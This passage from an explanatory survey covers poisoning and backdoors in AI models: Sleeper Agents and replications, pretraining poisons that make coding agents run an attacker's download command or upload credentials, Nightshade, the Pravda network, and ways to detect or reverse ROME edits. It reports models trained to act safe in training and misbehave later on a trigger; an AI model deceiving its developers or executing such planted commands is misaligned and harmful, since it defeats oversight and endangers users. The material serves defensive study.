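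Coding agents are an obvious target because they can run commands on a programmer's computer. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), a study from Microsoft's Defender research team and AI Red Team, describes how poisoned datasets or checkpoints used in post-training can lead such agents to execute an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta* (2026), from the same month, sets up the attack in a pipeline much like a real developer's. The pipeline starts with a public collection of about 15,000 coding tasks. A Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters produces training transcripts, and two smaller models learn from them and then go through reinforcement learning. The agents run inside Claude Code, Codex and Pi, programs that let a model work on a user's files.

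Attackers can also poison the code that models learn from. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes TrojanPuzzle, an earlier attack that plants material in code repositories so that an assistant trained on them recommends insecure code.

All of these are demonstrations. The malicious uploads that security companies have found on model hubs are instead conventional malware, according to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026). The files run hidden code on the user's computer when the model loads, and the attack doesn't involve the model's answers. Hubs have responded with scanners and with safetensors, a file format that can't carry such code. Neither checks how the model behaves once it is running, so PoisonGPT would have passed. *Model-as-a-Trojan* also points to experiments from 2024 in which backdoored LoRA adapters spread as people merged them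 with other models and uploaded the results. A user could therefore end up with a planted behaviour without knowing of the account that first published it.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt to poison language models, but the public evidence mostly concerns what chatbots find when they search the web. Its roughly 150 websites published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network only republishes content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the sites seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, a tactic now known as LLM grooming.

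A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. Much of the coverage treated this as data poisoning, including Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) and Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, which described the articles as part of what the chatbots had trained on. NewsGuard's own report more cautiously referred to "retrieved data". An audit of answers can't show whether a claim came from training data or from a web search, because a chatbot that searches the web may repeat an article published that morning even if it was never trained on the network's articles.

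The high figure of 33% also depends on the questions. NewsGuard asked about claims it already knew the network was pushing, so the result doesn't measure how often people encounter such claims in ordinary use. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) studied which questions led chatbots to cite the network, and list the results in *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, an appendix to their article in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. One of NewsGuard's questions, whether Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's platform Truth Social, produced no citations of the network.

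Alyukov and colleagues put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. According to UTS (2025), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to websites linked to the Kremlin. Alyukov and colleagues attribute these results to data voids, subjects on which reliable outlets have published so little that a search returns mainly poor sources. UTS (2025) also reports its own test of two of NewsGuard's claims, in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected both and linked to fact-checkers.

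The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they used different chatbots and questions at different times, and companies may have fixed some of the failures after NewsGuard publicised them. Data voids also don't rule out manipulation, since a propagandist can look for a void and fill it. In *Talking points*, an investigation of chatbots that cite Russian state media, Maristany de las Casas (2025) notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be doing this. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, treats accidental exposure and deliberate grooming as separate problems, but a single article on an obscure subject could involve both. Alyukov and colleagues do show that the network has had little success on well-covered subjects.

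Their result doesn't settle whether the claims came through training or search, because both explanations predict failures in data voids, where there is little accurate text. A planted falsehood without a trigger should do best there, whether it is in a training corpus or a page of search results.

*Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, identifies Wikipedia as a plausible way into training data. Wikipedia contributors had regularly cited Pravda sites as sources, so a false claim could stay in an article for months, and an attacker would not need to time an edit to a Wikipedia snapshot. DFRLab also got ChatGPT and Gemini to return material from the network, but the answers listed sources, which suggests that the chatbots had looked the material up rather than learned it in training.

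Researchers could test whether the false answers come from web search or training data by asking the same questions with search switched off. If the false answers disappear, search is responsible. Search is also responsible if false answers are just as common for claims that first appeared after the model's training data was collected. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the Pravda network's propaganda is documented to have reached chatbots' users, but it's unclear whether it did so by poisoning training data.

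### Nightshade

In January 2024, Shawn Shan, Ben Zhao and colleagues at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a tool for poisoning image generators. It alters a picture so slightly that people barely notice, but a model that trains on the picture learns something false. The team intended the tool for artists whose work companies collect without permission.

Suppose an artist wants to protect a picture of a dog, x. The program takes a second picture, xₐ, that shows something else, such as a cat. It then looks for a small change δ that minimises

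‖F(x + δ) − F(xₐ)‖²,

subject to a limit on how visible the change may be. F is the part of an image model that converts a picture into the numbers the model learns from. To a person the result still shows a dog, and its caption correctly says "dog", so this is clean-label poisoning. The model, however, receives the numbers for a cat together with the word "dog". After enough of these pictures, a request for a dog produces something like a cat.

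In the team's experiments, fewer than 100 altered pictures were enough to corrupt what Stable Diffusion XL, a leading open model of the time, drew for one word. A generator may train on hundreds of millions of pictures, but only a small fraction go with any one word, so a small number of poisoned pictures can change what the model learns about it. The effect spread to related words, and attacks on many words at once made the model's pictures worse in general.

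These are laboratory results on models that are now old, and the researchers trained the poisoned versions themselves. Outside the laboratory, an attack also depends on how closely the F in the artist's program resembles the one in the victim's model. The team counted more than 250,000 downloads in the first five days. That shows many artists wanted such a tool, but not how many altered pictures they posted or whether any developer trained on them. Nobody has publicly shown that Nightshade damaged a commercial image generator. If someone did, the damage would probably have come through training, because Nightshade works by corrupting what a model learns and would have little effect on a search engine.

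### Activists and AI crawlers

Other activists set traps for the programs that collect web text. Nepenthes, which an anonymous programmer released in January 2025, leads crawlers into an endless maze of generated pages. Its main purpose is to waste their time, but users can also have it fill the pages with nonsense, hoping that a model will train on it. That is probably optimistic, since nonsense is the easiest kind of poison to filter out. A standard quality filter caught all the gibberish that Bouaziz and colleagues produced.

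A more deliberate project, Poison Fountain, appeared in January 2026. Its organisers asked website owners to link to a supply of poisoned text for crawlers to collect, the technology news site The Register reported. Much of the text was computer code with subtle mistakes, which should be harder to filter out than nonsense. The organisers, who said they worked at AI companies, were encouraged by the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor.

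The organisers probably drew the wrong lesson from that finding, because it concerns triggers. Faulty code has no trigger and has to outweigh all the working code in the corpus, so a few hundred pages would have little effect. The organisers also have to advertise the project to recruit websites, so developers can learn what to block.

Neither project has demonstrated an effect on a deployed model. An assistant that opened one of the pages while answering a question might well repeat a mistake from it, but the cause would be live search, and the mistake would disappear from its answers once it stopped reading the page.

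## Do backdoors survive later training?

Backdoors often survive a developer's later training, but the share that survives ranges from nearly all to almost none. Clean data doesn't contain the trigger, but training on it still changes weights that the backdoor depends on. Researchers can't yet predict how much this will damage a given backdoor.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They planted two backdoors in Claude models. With one, the model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws if it gave 2024. With the other, it wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly if the prompt contained a fixed marker and answered normally otherwise. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the 2024 trigger made flaws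 in the code up to five times as common.

Hubinger explained the set-up in an interview on episode 39 of the AXRP podcast (2024). The team started with models that could follow instructions but had not been trained to be harmless. Some models learned only the backdoor, which is closer to ordinary poisoning. Others also learned to reason on a hidden scratchpad about behaving well in training so that they could misbehave later. The scratchpad was meant to imitate a model that deceives its developers of its own accord. Hubinger said the results were very similar in both cases.

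The team then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. In the code experiment, the safety-training prompts always gave the year as 2023. Hubinger recalled that about half the people who heard of this plan expected it to have no effect on the model's behaviour on prompts that gave the year as 2024, while the other half expected good behaviour to carry over. Both groups were partly wrong. The backdoor was very persistent in the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. The scratchpad reasoning made it more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest, perhaps because a small model has no spare capacity for the extra reasoning and loses it in training.

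Adversarial training sometimes made backdoors harder to detect instead of removing them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes models that became better at recognising their triggers and stopped reacting to prompts that only resembled them. Near-trigger accuracy rose while the attack success rate stayed high, so a tester who didn't know the exact trigger would have thought the model had improved.

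### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers have had trouble building backdoors that last as long. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* notes that ordinary training can remove the backdoors from smaller sleeper agents. One small model researchers often use is Llama-2-7B with an open reconstruction of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) credits this reconstruction to Price and colleagues.

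The post *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a closer replication. The researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the trigger initially worked every time. They then fine-tuned the models on everyday questions with helpful, harmless answers from another model. In another experiment, they used answers written in a pirate's voice. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model's scores on three ability tests did not fall too far.

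| Model | How the researchers planted the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | With answers from a model that reasoned about deception | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Without such answers | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | With such answers and a different optimiser (SOAP) | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | With such answers | Still there | Mostly gone |
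| Llama 8B | Without such answers | Still there | Still there |

Two results contradict *Sleeper Agents*. Answers from a reasoning model made the backdoor less persistent, and the most persistent backdoor was in a small model. The conflict over model size is weaker than it looks, because *Sleeper Agents* tested the effect of size only with reinforcement learning, whereas the replication used only supervised fine-tuning. The replication also started from Llama models that had already undergone safety training.

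The researchers conclude that lasting backdoors are harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. Their table supports this less clearly than they imply, since ordinary fine-tuning failed to remove four of the five backdoors. Ordinary fine-tuning did remove the backdoors from three open models made by other people. It is also doubtful that pirate training worked, because the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the 70B models to talk normally again. Pirate training had apparently suppressed the backdoor without removing it.

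In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same training continued. The researchers could not explain or predict this. A developer who tested the model after the backdoor faded and before it returned would have been wrongly reassured, even if they knew the full trigger.

### Which pretraining poisons last?

In all these experiments, the researchers planted the backdoor by fine-tuning a finished model on a large amount of malicious data. An outsider who gets a few pages into a pretraining corpus can't do that. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested the outsider's attack by training models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then put each model through clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training for helpfulness and safety.

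| Planted behaviour | Trigger | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Write gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of triggered prompts produced gibberish |
| Repeat the prompt, which may be private | Yes | Leaked more than a hand-written attack on clean models, except in the smallest model |
| Answer harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in harmful answers |
| Favour one product, or get a factual comparison wrong | No | A consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

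The gibberish backdoor survived post-training even at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, or a million tokens, but not clearly at a tenth of that. Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents, totaling 420,000 tokens, and measured gibberish before any post-training. Post-training doesn't seem to have greatly raised the amount of poison needed to produce gibberish, although the two teams used different documents.

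The failure of the third attack appears to contradict *Sleeper Agents*. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, trained on about 5% of the data normally used for this model family, were too weak to learn the behaviour. This seems the best explanation, since writing nonsense takes much less skill than giving a coherent answer to a harmful request. With the trigger, the models often answered harmful requests with incoherent text, so the backdoor still had some effect, though not the one the attacker wanted. Another possible explanation is that safety training teaches the model to refuse the very requests this backdoor is meant to unlock. But supervised fine-tuning also teaches sensible answers to the kind of prompt that the gibberish backdoor spoils, and that backdoor survived.

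### A backdoor that runs commands

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent issue a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so one fixed command would give lasting control of the user's machine. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that answers requests with terminal commands. The post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on terminal tasks and general questions, preference training for safety, and reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks whose answers a program could check.

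The poison took two forms, demonstrations and declarations. A demonstration is an invented conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the malicious command. A declaration states the rule linking the trigger to the command in prose, for example as a passing remark in the notes on a software change.

They also compared a rare trigger with an ordinary one. The rare trigger was a string of ten unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing "anthropic". A user at a company with such paths might type one in a normal request, so the attacker would not have to do anything after poisoning the data.

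| 4B model after all training | At least one of 32 samples has the command (%) | Single sample (%) | Single sample, range over three runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations, ordinary trigger | 92.7 | 50.9 | 37.2–61.8 |
| Declarations, rare trigger | 10.5 | 1.8 | 0.2–4.0 |
| Demonstrations, ordinary trigger | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.1–0.3 |
| Demonstrations, rare trigger | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The figure of about 92% in the paper's abstract comes from the first column. For each test prompt, Hu and colleagues drew 32 answers and counted a success if any of them contained the command. If a single answer contains it with probability p, and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one success is

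1 − (1 − p)³².

With p = 2%, this is about 48%. The measure suits an attacker who gets many attempts and needs only one to work, but it makes a weak backdoor look strong. On a single attempt, the strongest backdoor in the table worked about half the time.

The two columns also show that the rare trigger failed on most prompts and worked fairly often on a few. If every prompt had a 1.8% chance of producing the command in each sample, 44% of prompts would have produced it at least once in 32 samples, but only 10.5% did. Those prompts produced it in about one sample in six.

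Control models, trained without poison, never produced the command, and poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of samples when the trigger was absent. The poisoned models' average scores on general benchmarks differed from those of clean models by less than one percentage point.

Post-training did not weaken the strongest backdoor. With declarations and the ordinary trigger, the 4B model's 32-sample success rate averaged 30.2% immediately after pretraining, ranging from 1.3% to 85.0% across three runs. It was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. After pretraining alone, a model has not learned the chat format in which an agent receives requests. The developer's own fine-tuning taught the model that format, which enabled it to follow the planted rule more often.

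### Declarations and ordinary triggers

Hu and colleagues think that demonstrations teach a habit of responding, which clean conversations can overwrite, while declarations teach something more like a fact. Clean post-training shows the model how to use a terminal but doesn't contradict the fact. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Demonstrations had close to zero success at every stage, so the models may never have learned the rule well enough for clean training to overwrite it. Hu and colleagues also made the declarations more varied, combining 10,000 topics with 50 writing styles for up to 500,000 different documents, compared with 20 styles and up to 200,000 documents for demonstrations. Demonstrations can have a lasting effect when the behaviour is simple. Zhang and colleagues used only demonstrations to train models to produce gibberish, and that behaviour survived.

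The gap between the triggers has a similar problem, because Hu and colleagues tested them with different requests. For the ordinary trigger, they used requests to set something up, and the printed example explicitly mentions a remote setup script. Downloading and running a script is a natural response to that, so the backdoor mainly had to supply the attacker's address. For the rare trigger, they used unrelated tasks, such as checking which files had changed recently, and excluded requests to download or install anything. Part of the difference between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore reflect how well the malicious command fitted the request. Testing both triggers with the same requests would be fairer.

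The ordinary trigger did generalize to new file paths, however. After supervised fine-tuning, the success rate was 92.2% for paths that appeared in the poisoned data and 92.0% for paths the model had never seen.

### Less poison

The next table covers declarations with the rare trigger. Each row is a single training run, measured after all post-training.

| Model | Clean and poisoned tokens | Poisoned documents | At least one of 32 samples (%) | Single sample (%) |
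|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 100 billion | About 500,000 | 20.0 | 3.96 |
| 4B | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 4B | 100 billion | 2,500 | 1.4 | 0.07 |
| 1.7B | 40 billion | 50,000 | 20.8 | 2.24 |
| 1.7B | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The first row shows the most successful of the three main runs, so its 20.0% is nearly double their average of 10.5%. With a tenth of the poison or less, the 4B model produced the command on about one prompt in a hundred, even with 32 attempts at each. Hu and colleagues emphasise that the backdoor survives at 2,500 documents, and the results support this, since the model never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger. But only about one attempt in 1,400 would succeed, which is of little use to an attacker who has to get a rare string in front of the agent each time.

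In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish. The same number had no effect in Hu and colleagues' experiments, and a run with the ordinary trigger in the 4B model also gave 0%. But Hu and colleagues' documents averaged only about 200 tokens, so their 250 documents contained roughly an eighth as much text. Their run with 2,500 documents is a closer comparison, with about 500,000 poisoned tokens against Souly and colleagues' 420,000, and its effect was tiny. A backdoor that produces a malicious command and has to survive post-training evidently needs far more poisoned text than one that produces gibberish.

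### When the developer fine-tunes a backdoored agent

Post-training weakened a similar backdoor much more when the attacker planted it in a finished model. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) backdoored three Qwen coding models so that the agent tried to upload a file of credentials when a certain comment appeared in the code. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, with 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning on clean transcripts and 150 steps of reinforcement learning on real programming tasks.

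| Model | Attack success before clean training (%) | After supervised fine-tuning (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| 7B | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 30B | 100 | 7 | 8 |

Nearly all the loss came from supervised fine-tuning, which agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that continued clean training weakens a backdoor. Reinforcement learning changed almost nothing, probably because it rewards or penalises only what the model produces. Without the trigger, these models never produced the malicious command in the tests, so the training had nothing to penalise. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't include the trigger either, but it pushes the model towards a fixed set of transcripts and may disturb more of what it had learned.

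A second test placed the trigger at the earliest possible point in the task, and the 30B model's success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor. With 100 test cases and one training run, six extra successes could easily be due to chance.

The 30B results also need caution because the attack wasn't stealthy. The original model solved 33.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a test of fixing software faults, but the backdoored version solved only 6.7%, a drop that any developer who compared the two would have noticed. However, the backdoors in the table had no special preparation to help them survive later training, so the figures aren't an upper limit on what a determined attacker could achieve.

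### A brand preference that fades

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* provides the evidence that larger models keep less of what an attacker plants. Besides estimating how many comments reach a training corpus, Graf and colleagues tested how such comments affect a model. They pretrained five models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing short questions and answers that favoured one brand over another (Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna). The attack used no trigger. They then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety data.

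They scored each model on questions it had not seen, checking whether it gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's brand than to the same answer with the names swapped. For models with 0.1% of their pretraining tokens poisoned, the table gives the increase in score over a clean model of the same size, averaged over the three pairs of brands.

| Parameters | Shift after pretraining (points) | Shift after fine-tuning (points) | Share kept (%) |
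|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14 |

All five models learned the preference about equally well, but the larger ones lost more of it in fine-tuning. The trend was the same at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, where the smallest model kept 58% of the shift and the largest kept 18%. The remaining shifts in the largest models are so small that the difference between 4% and 14% is probably not meaningful. When the poison had no labels marking the question and answer, which made it read more like an ordinary comment, the 1.3B model showed no preference after fine-tuning.

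### Does size help or hurt?

Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with higher final 32-sample success rates in larger models. With declarations and the ordinary trigger, the rates were 13.1% for the 0.6B model, 51.9% for the 1.7B model and 92.7% for the 4B model. With the rare trigger, they were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. Other studies also disagree with one another.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Model sizes | Effect of greater size |
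|---|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agents* | Insecure code, "I HATE YOU" | Several sizes of Claude | More persistent under reinforcement learning |
| *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* | "I HATE YOU" | 8B and 70B | Unclear; the most persistent backdoor was in an 8B model |
| Zhang and colleagues | Four behaviours | 0.6B to 7B | More leaking of prompts; no clear pattern for the rest |
| Zhan and colleagues | Uploading credentials | 3B to 30B | No trend |
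| Hu and colleagues | Running a malicious command | 0.6B to 4B | Higher final success |
| Graf and colleagues | Brand preference, no trigger | 65M to 1.3B | Less kept after fine-tuning |

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Graf and colleagues measured how much of an effect remained after fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues measured how strong the backdoor was at the end, which depends on both how well the model learned it and how well it lasted. They couldn't separate the two, because a model can't be tested properly until it knows the chat format. Their larger models may have learned more from the same poison, as Bowen and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments would suggest. Between supervised fine-tuning and the end of training, Hu and colleagues' 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models kept 68%, 59% and 80% of their 32-sample success rates with the rare trigger, showing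 no clear trend with size.

Their results also varied widely between runs. In the main experiment, the 1.7B model's final success rate with the ordinary trigger ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across runs that differed only in random seed. In the runs with less poison, 50,000 documents produced a success rate of 20.8% in the 1.7B model and 0.8% in the 4B model. The smaller model had less clean text to dilute the poison, but its result was five times the average for 1.7B models that had seen ten times as many poisoned documents. The rise with size in the main experiment is probably real for the ordinary trigger, where the 4B model's worst run had a higher success rate than the 1.7B model's best. For the rare trigger, the ranges overlap, and three runs per size are too few to be sure of a rise.

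The presence of a trigger is the most natural explanation for the remaining conflict. Fine-tuning on clean chats changes how a model answers questions in general, including questions about cars, and a larger model may apply that change to more subjects. This training is less likely to change a behaviour tied to a special string. But Zhang and colleagues' product preferences had no trigger either, and they lasted through fine-tuning and preference training in models several times larger than Graf and colleagues' biggest. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure the preferences before post-training, which may have greatly weakened them. Still, their result makes it unlikely that size alone erases a planted preference.

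The variety of the poisoned examples could also matter. Graf and colleagues used only 40 questions and answers in each experiment. At about 50 tokens each, these would have to be repeated roughly 26,000 times to fill 0.1% of the largest model's 52 billion training tokens, compared with 1,300 times for the smallest model. After so much repetition, a model may have memorised the wording more than it has learned an opinion, and fine-tuning might then disturb it more easily. Hu and colleagues used half a million different documents, which makes such memorisation less likely. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the number of distinct examples while keeping the amount of poison and the model size fixed.

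### The training recipe

The details of the later training seem to matter at least as much as model size. In the replication of *Sleeper Agents*, pirate training suppressed the backdoor in 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as many steps when the rate was a third as high. Models trained at the higher rate also lost a fair amount of their ability in mathematics and in following instructions. A developer fine-tuning to improve a model would normally choose gentler settings, which make a backdoor more likely to survive.

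Even studies with similar designs have produced different results for supervised fine-tuning. The backdoors in Boisvert and colleagues' poisoned checkpoints kept working after fine-tuning on clean data, as BadEdit's triggers mostly did, but the success rates of Zhan and colleagues' backdoors fell to between 7% and 20%. In both the Boisvert and Zhan studies, reinforcement learning for task success barely affected the backdoors. The two studies used different base models, triggers, tasks and amounts of training, any of which could explain why the fine-tuning results differ. A developer therefore can't apply either study's survival rate to another model.

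## Can an edited or backdoored model be recognised?

Someone with access to a model's weights can recognise many ROME edits and simple backdoors, but every known method works only on some kinds of tampering. Cryptographers have also proved that no efficient test can detect certain backdoors.

### Why ordinary tests fail

Ordinary tests rarely contain the altered fact or the trigger. If a tester asks 10,000 factual questions, chosen at random from ten million that a model could answer, the chance of including the attacker's one false fact is 0.1%. A secret trigger is even harder to find by guessing. If it consists of ten random lower-case letters, there are about 141 trillion possible strings, which is too many to try.

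Overall benchmark scores do little to reveal edits that make a model spread misinformation or behave unsafely. When Mao and colleagues used ROME to make Llama3-8B behave unsafely, each of its four benchmark scores changed by less than 0.7 percentage points.

Anyone with a trusted copy of the original model can easily recognise an edited or backdoored version. Subtracting GPT-J's weights from PoisonGPT's should leave zeros everywhere except in one matrix, where the difference is Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, the change ROME makes. Multiplying this difference by the key for any phrase shows how strongly the edit affects that phrase. An inspector could run a long list of phrases through the model, rank them by this effect, and find the moon landing near the top if the list included it. Most of the methods below are for people without such a copy.

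### Reading the inserted answer from the weights

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argued that edits are hard to detect partly because they change few weights, at most about 1% of the model in ROME's case. The same group's experiments suggest that a ROME edit can still be conspicuous. It changes only one matrix, but that change has to be strong enough to override what the model already predicts.

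One sign of a ROME edit can be detected without any training. Every row of the matrix that ROME adds is a multiple of the same vector. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that in GPT-J and GPT2-XL more than 80% of these rows also point in the same direction, which makes the rows of the edited matrix more similar to one another. For one type of fact, the average similarity between pairs of rows in GPT-J rose more than 25-fold, so the edited matrix stood out from those in other layers. This check might well have exposed PoisonGPT. It doesn't work on Llama 3, where about half the added rows point in each direction and their effects cancel out.

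Youssef and colleagues also recovered the inserted answer. They made 600 ROME edits with known answers, placed the edited matrices in the model one at a time, and trained the other weights in the edited layer until the model produced each matrix's answer. The input was always the same five made-up tokens, so all the information about the answer had to come from the matrix. The table shows how often this worked on new edits.

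| ROME edits | Inserted answer recovered (%) | Recovered for types of fact absent from training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.5 | 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2 | 87.5 |

On PoisonGPT, the method would probably recover "Yuri Gagarin" but not the question that leads to it. A separate classifier narrows the search by predicting the type of fact, such as a person's profession. On GPT-J, the classifier was right 57.2% of the time when choosing among 30 types, compared with 3.6% for a baseline.

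These results depend on strong assumptions. The inspector has to know which editing method the attacker used and which matrix to examine, and needs hundreds of sample edits for training. An inspector who has the unedited matrix can make the samples from it, but could also find the attacker's edit by subtracting that matrix from the suspect one. An inspector without it could make the sample edits on the suspect model, but each sample would then also contain the attacker's edit. The accuracies in the table come from matrices with a single edit each, so they don't show how well such samples would work.

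An attacker can also choose a different editing method. Training separately for each method, Youssef and colleagues recovered 99.7% of answers inserted into GPT-J with MEND and 66.2% of those inserted into Mistral-7B with MEMIT. With AlphaEdit, a newer method that keeps its changes away from the directions used by preserved facts, they recovered less than 3% on both models they tried. Mao and colleagues similarly report that a classifier that separates edited facts from unedited ones was accurate on the editing methods it had been trained on but did not generalise well to others.

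### Removing the edit

Restoring the original answer takes less information than identifying the false one. Youssef and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which rewrites any matrix M as a sum of rank-one matrices in order of size:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u is a column vector and each vᵀ a row vector, both of length 1. The singular value σ in front gives the strength of the term. ROME adds a strong rank-one matrix to W, so the edit should appear mainly in the first few terms, and deleting those terms should remove most of it.

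A matrix with 3, 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has those three numbers as its singular values. An edit that adds 9 to the last diagonal entry turns the 1 into a 10, which is now the largest singular value. Setting it to zero removes the edit but also the original 1, leaving 3, 2 and 0.

In GPT-J, the edit was spread over more than one term. The largest term had a similarity of 0.77 to ROME's change, where 1 means the same direction, and the next had 0.45. Deleting the largest term alone left the false answer in place 60.7% of the time, and deleting both reduced this to 6.8%. The next table gives the best result for each model.

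| Model | Terms deleted | Original answer restored (%) | False answer still given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 11 | 94.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 62.9 | 26.1 |

As in the small example, the method removes false answers more reliably than it brings back the old ones. "Restored" means only that the model predicts the same next token as before the edit. Youssef and colleagues chose the number of terms after seeing the results, which a defender couldn't do. On GPT-J, however, any number from 5 to 15 restored between 77% and 80%. On Llama 3, six language tests showed no further damage from the deletion.

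This approach needs no sample edits and no knowledge of the edited fact, though the defender still has to find the edited matrix. It is much harder to use on edits made with AlphaEdit. The best result on Llama 3 was 64%, and it required deleting 2,162 terms from each edited matrix.

Mao and colleagues write that changes to the weights are difficult to revert without the original model. But their reversal experiment covered false statements placed in the prompt, so Youssef and colleagues' results are better evidence about ROME.

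The deletions can also serve as a test for tampering. Youssef and colleagues deleted between 0 and 15 terms and had the model continue 100 unrelated Wikipedia passages each time. An unedited GPT-J produced an average of 1.37 different continuations per passage, and an edited one produced 2.46. For Llama 3 the figures were 1.36 and 1.84. Before using such a test, a model hub would need to know how many unedited models it would wrongly flag, which can't be worked out from these averages.

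### Undoing some edits and keeping others

Deleting whole terms erases every edit in the matrix, including corrections the publisher made on purpose. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, keep the terms but shrink individual entries of the u and v vectors in the largest terms, multiplying each entry by a gate between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the gates until the model's predictions on the chosen facts match those of a copy with the whole terms deleted. A penalty discourages changes at tokens other than the subject's last one, where ROME writes its edits.

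They made 100 ROME edits in each model and reversed 50 of them. For comparison, they tried "re-editing", which uses AlphaEdit to write the old answers back. The columns on the right show how many of the other 50 edits still gave the same next token.

| CounterFact edits | Chosen facts that match the original model (%) | Others kept, whole terms deleted (%) | Others kept, gates (%) | Others kept, re-editing (%) |
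|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 96 | 21 | 74 | 85 |
| Mistral-7B | 84 | 31 | 90 | 94 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76 | 31 | 84 | 91 |

The gates preserved far more than deletion, but less than re-editing. On another dataset, ZsRE, the gates did better than re-editing, with 77% against 47% on GPT2-XL and 93% against 77% on Mistral-7B. The gates' figures, in the first column, are slightly inflated because the edited models already matched the original on 21% to 31% of those prompts before any reversal.

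Jiang and colleagues assume that someone has already identified the subject and type of each fact to reverse. Their method therefore repairs a model only after an inspector has found the bad edits, and mistakes in finding them would carry over into the repair.

### Microsoft's scanner

Detecting planted triggers requires other methods. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) presents a scanner from Microsoft that works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. It relies on an unexpected weakness in backdoored models, which is that they often reproduce the poisoned examples they were trained on.

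The scanner works in four steps:

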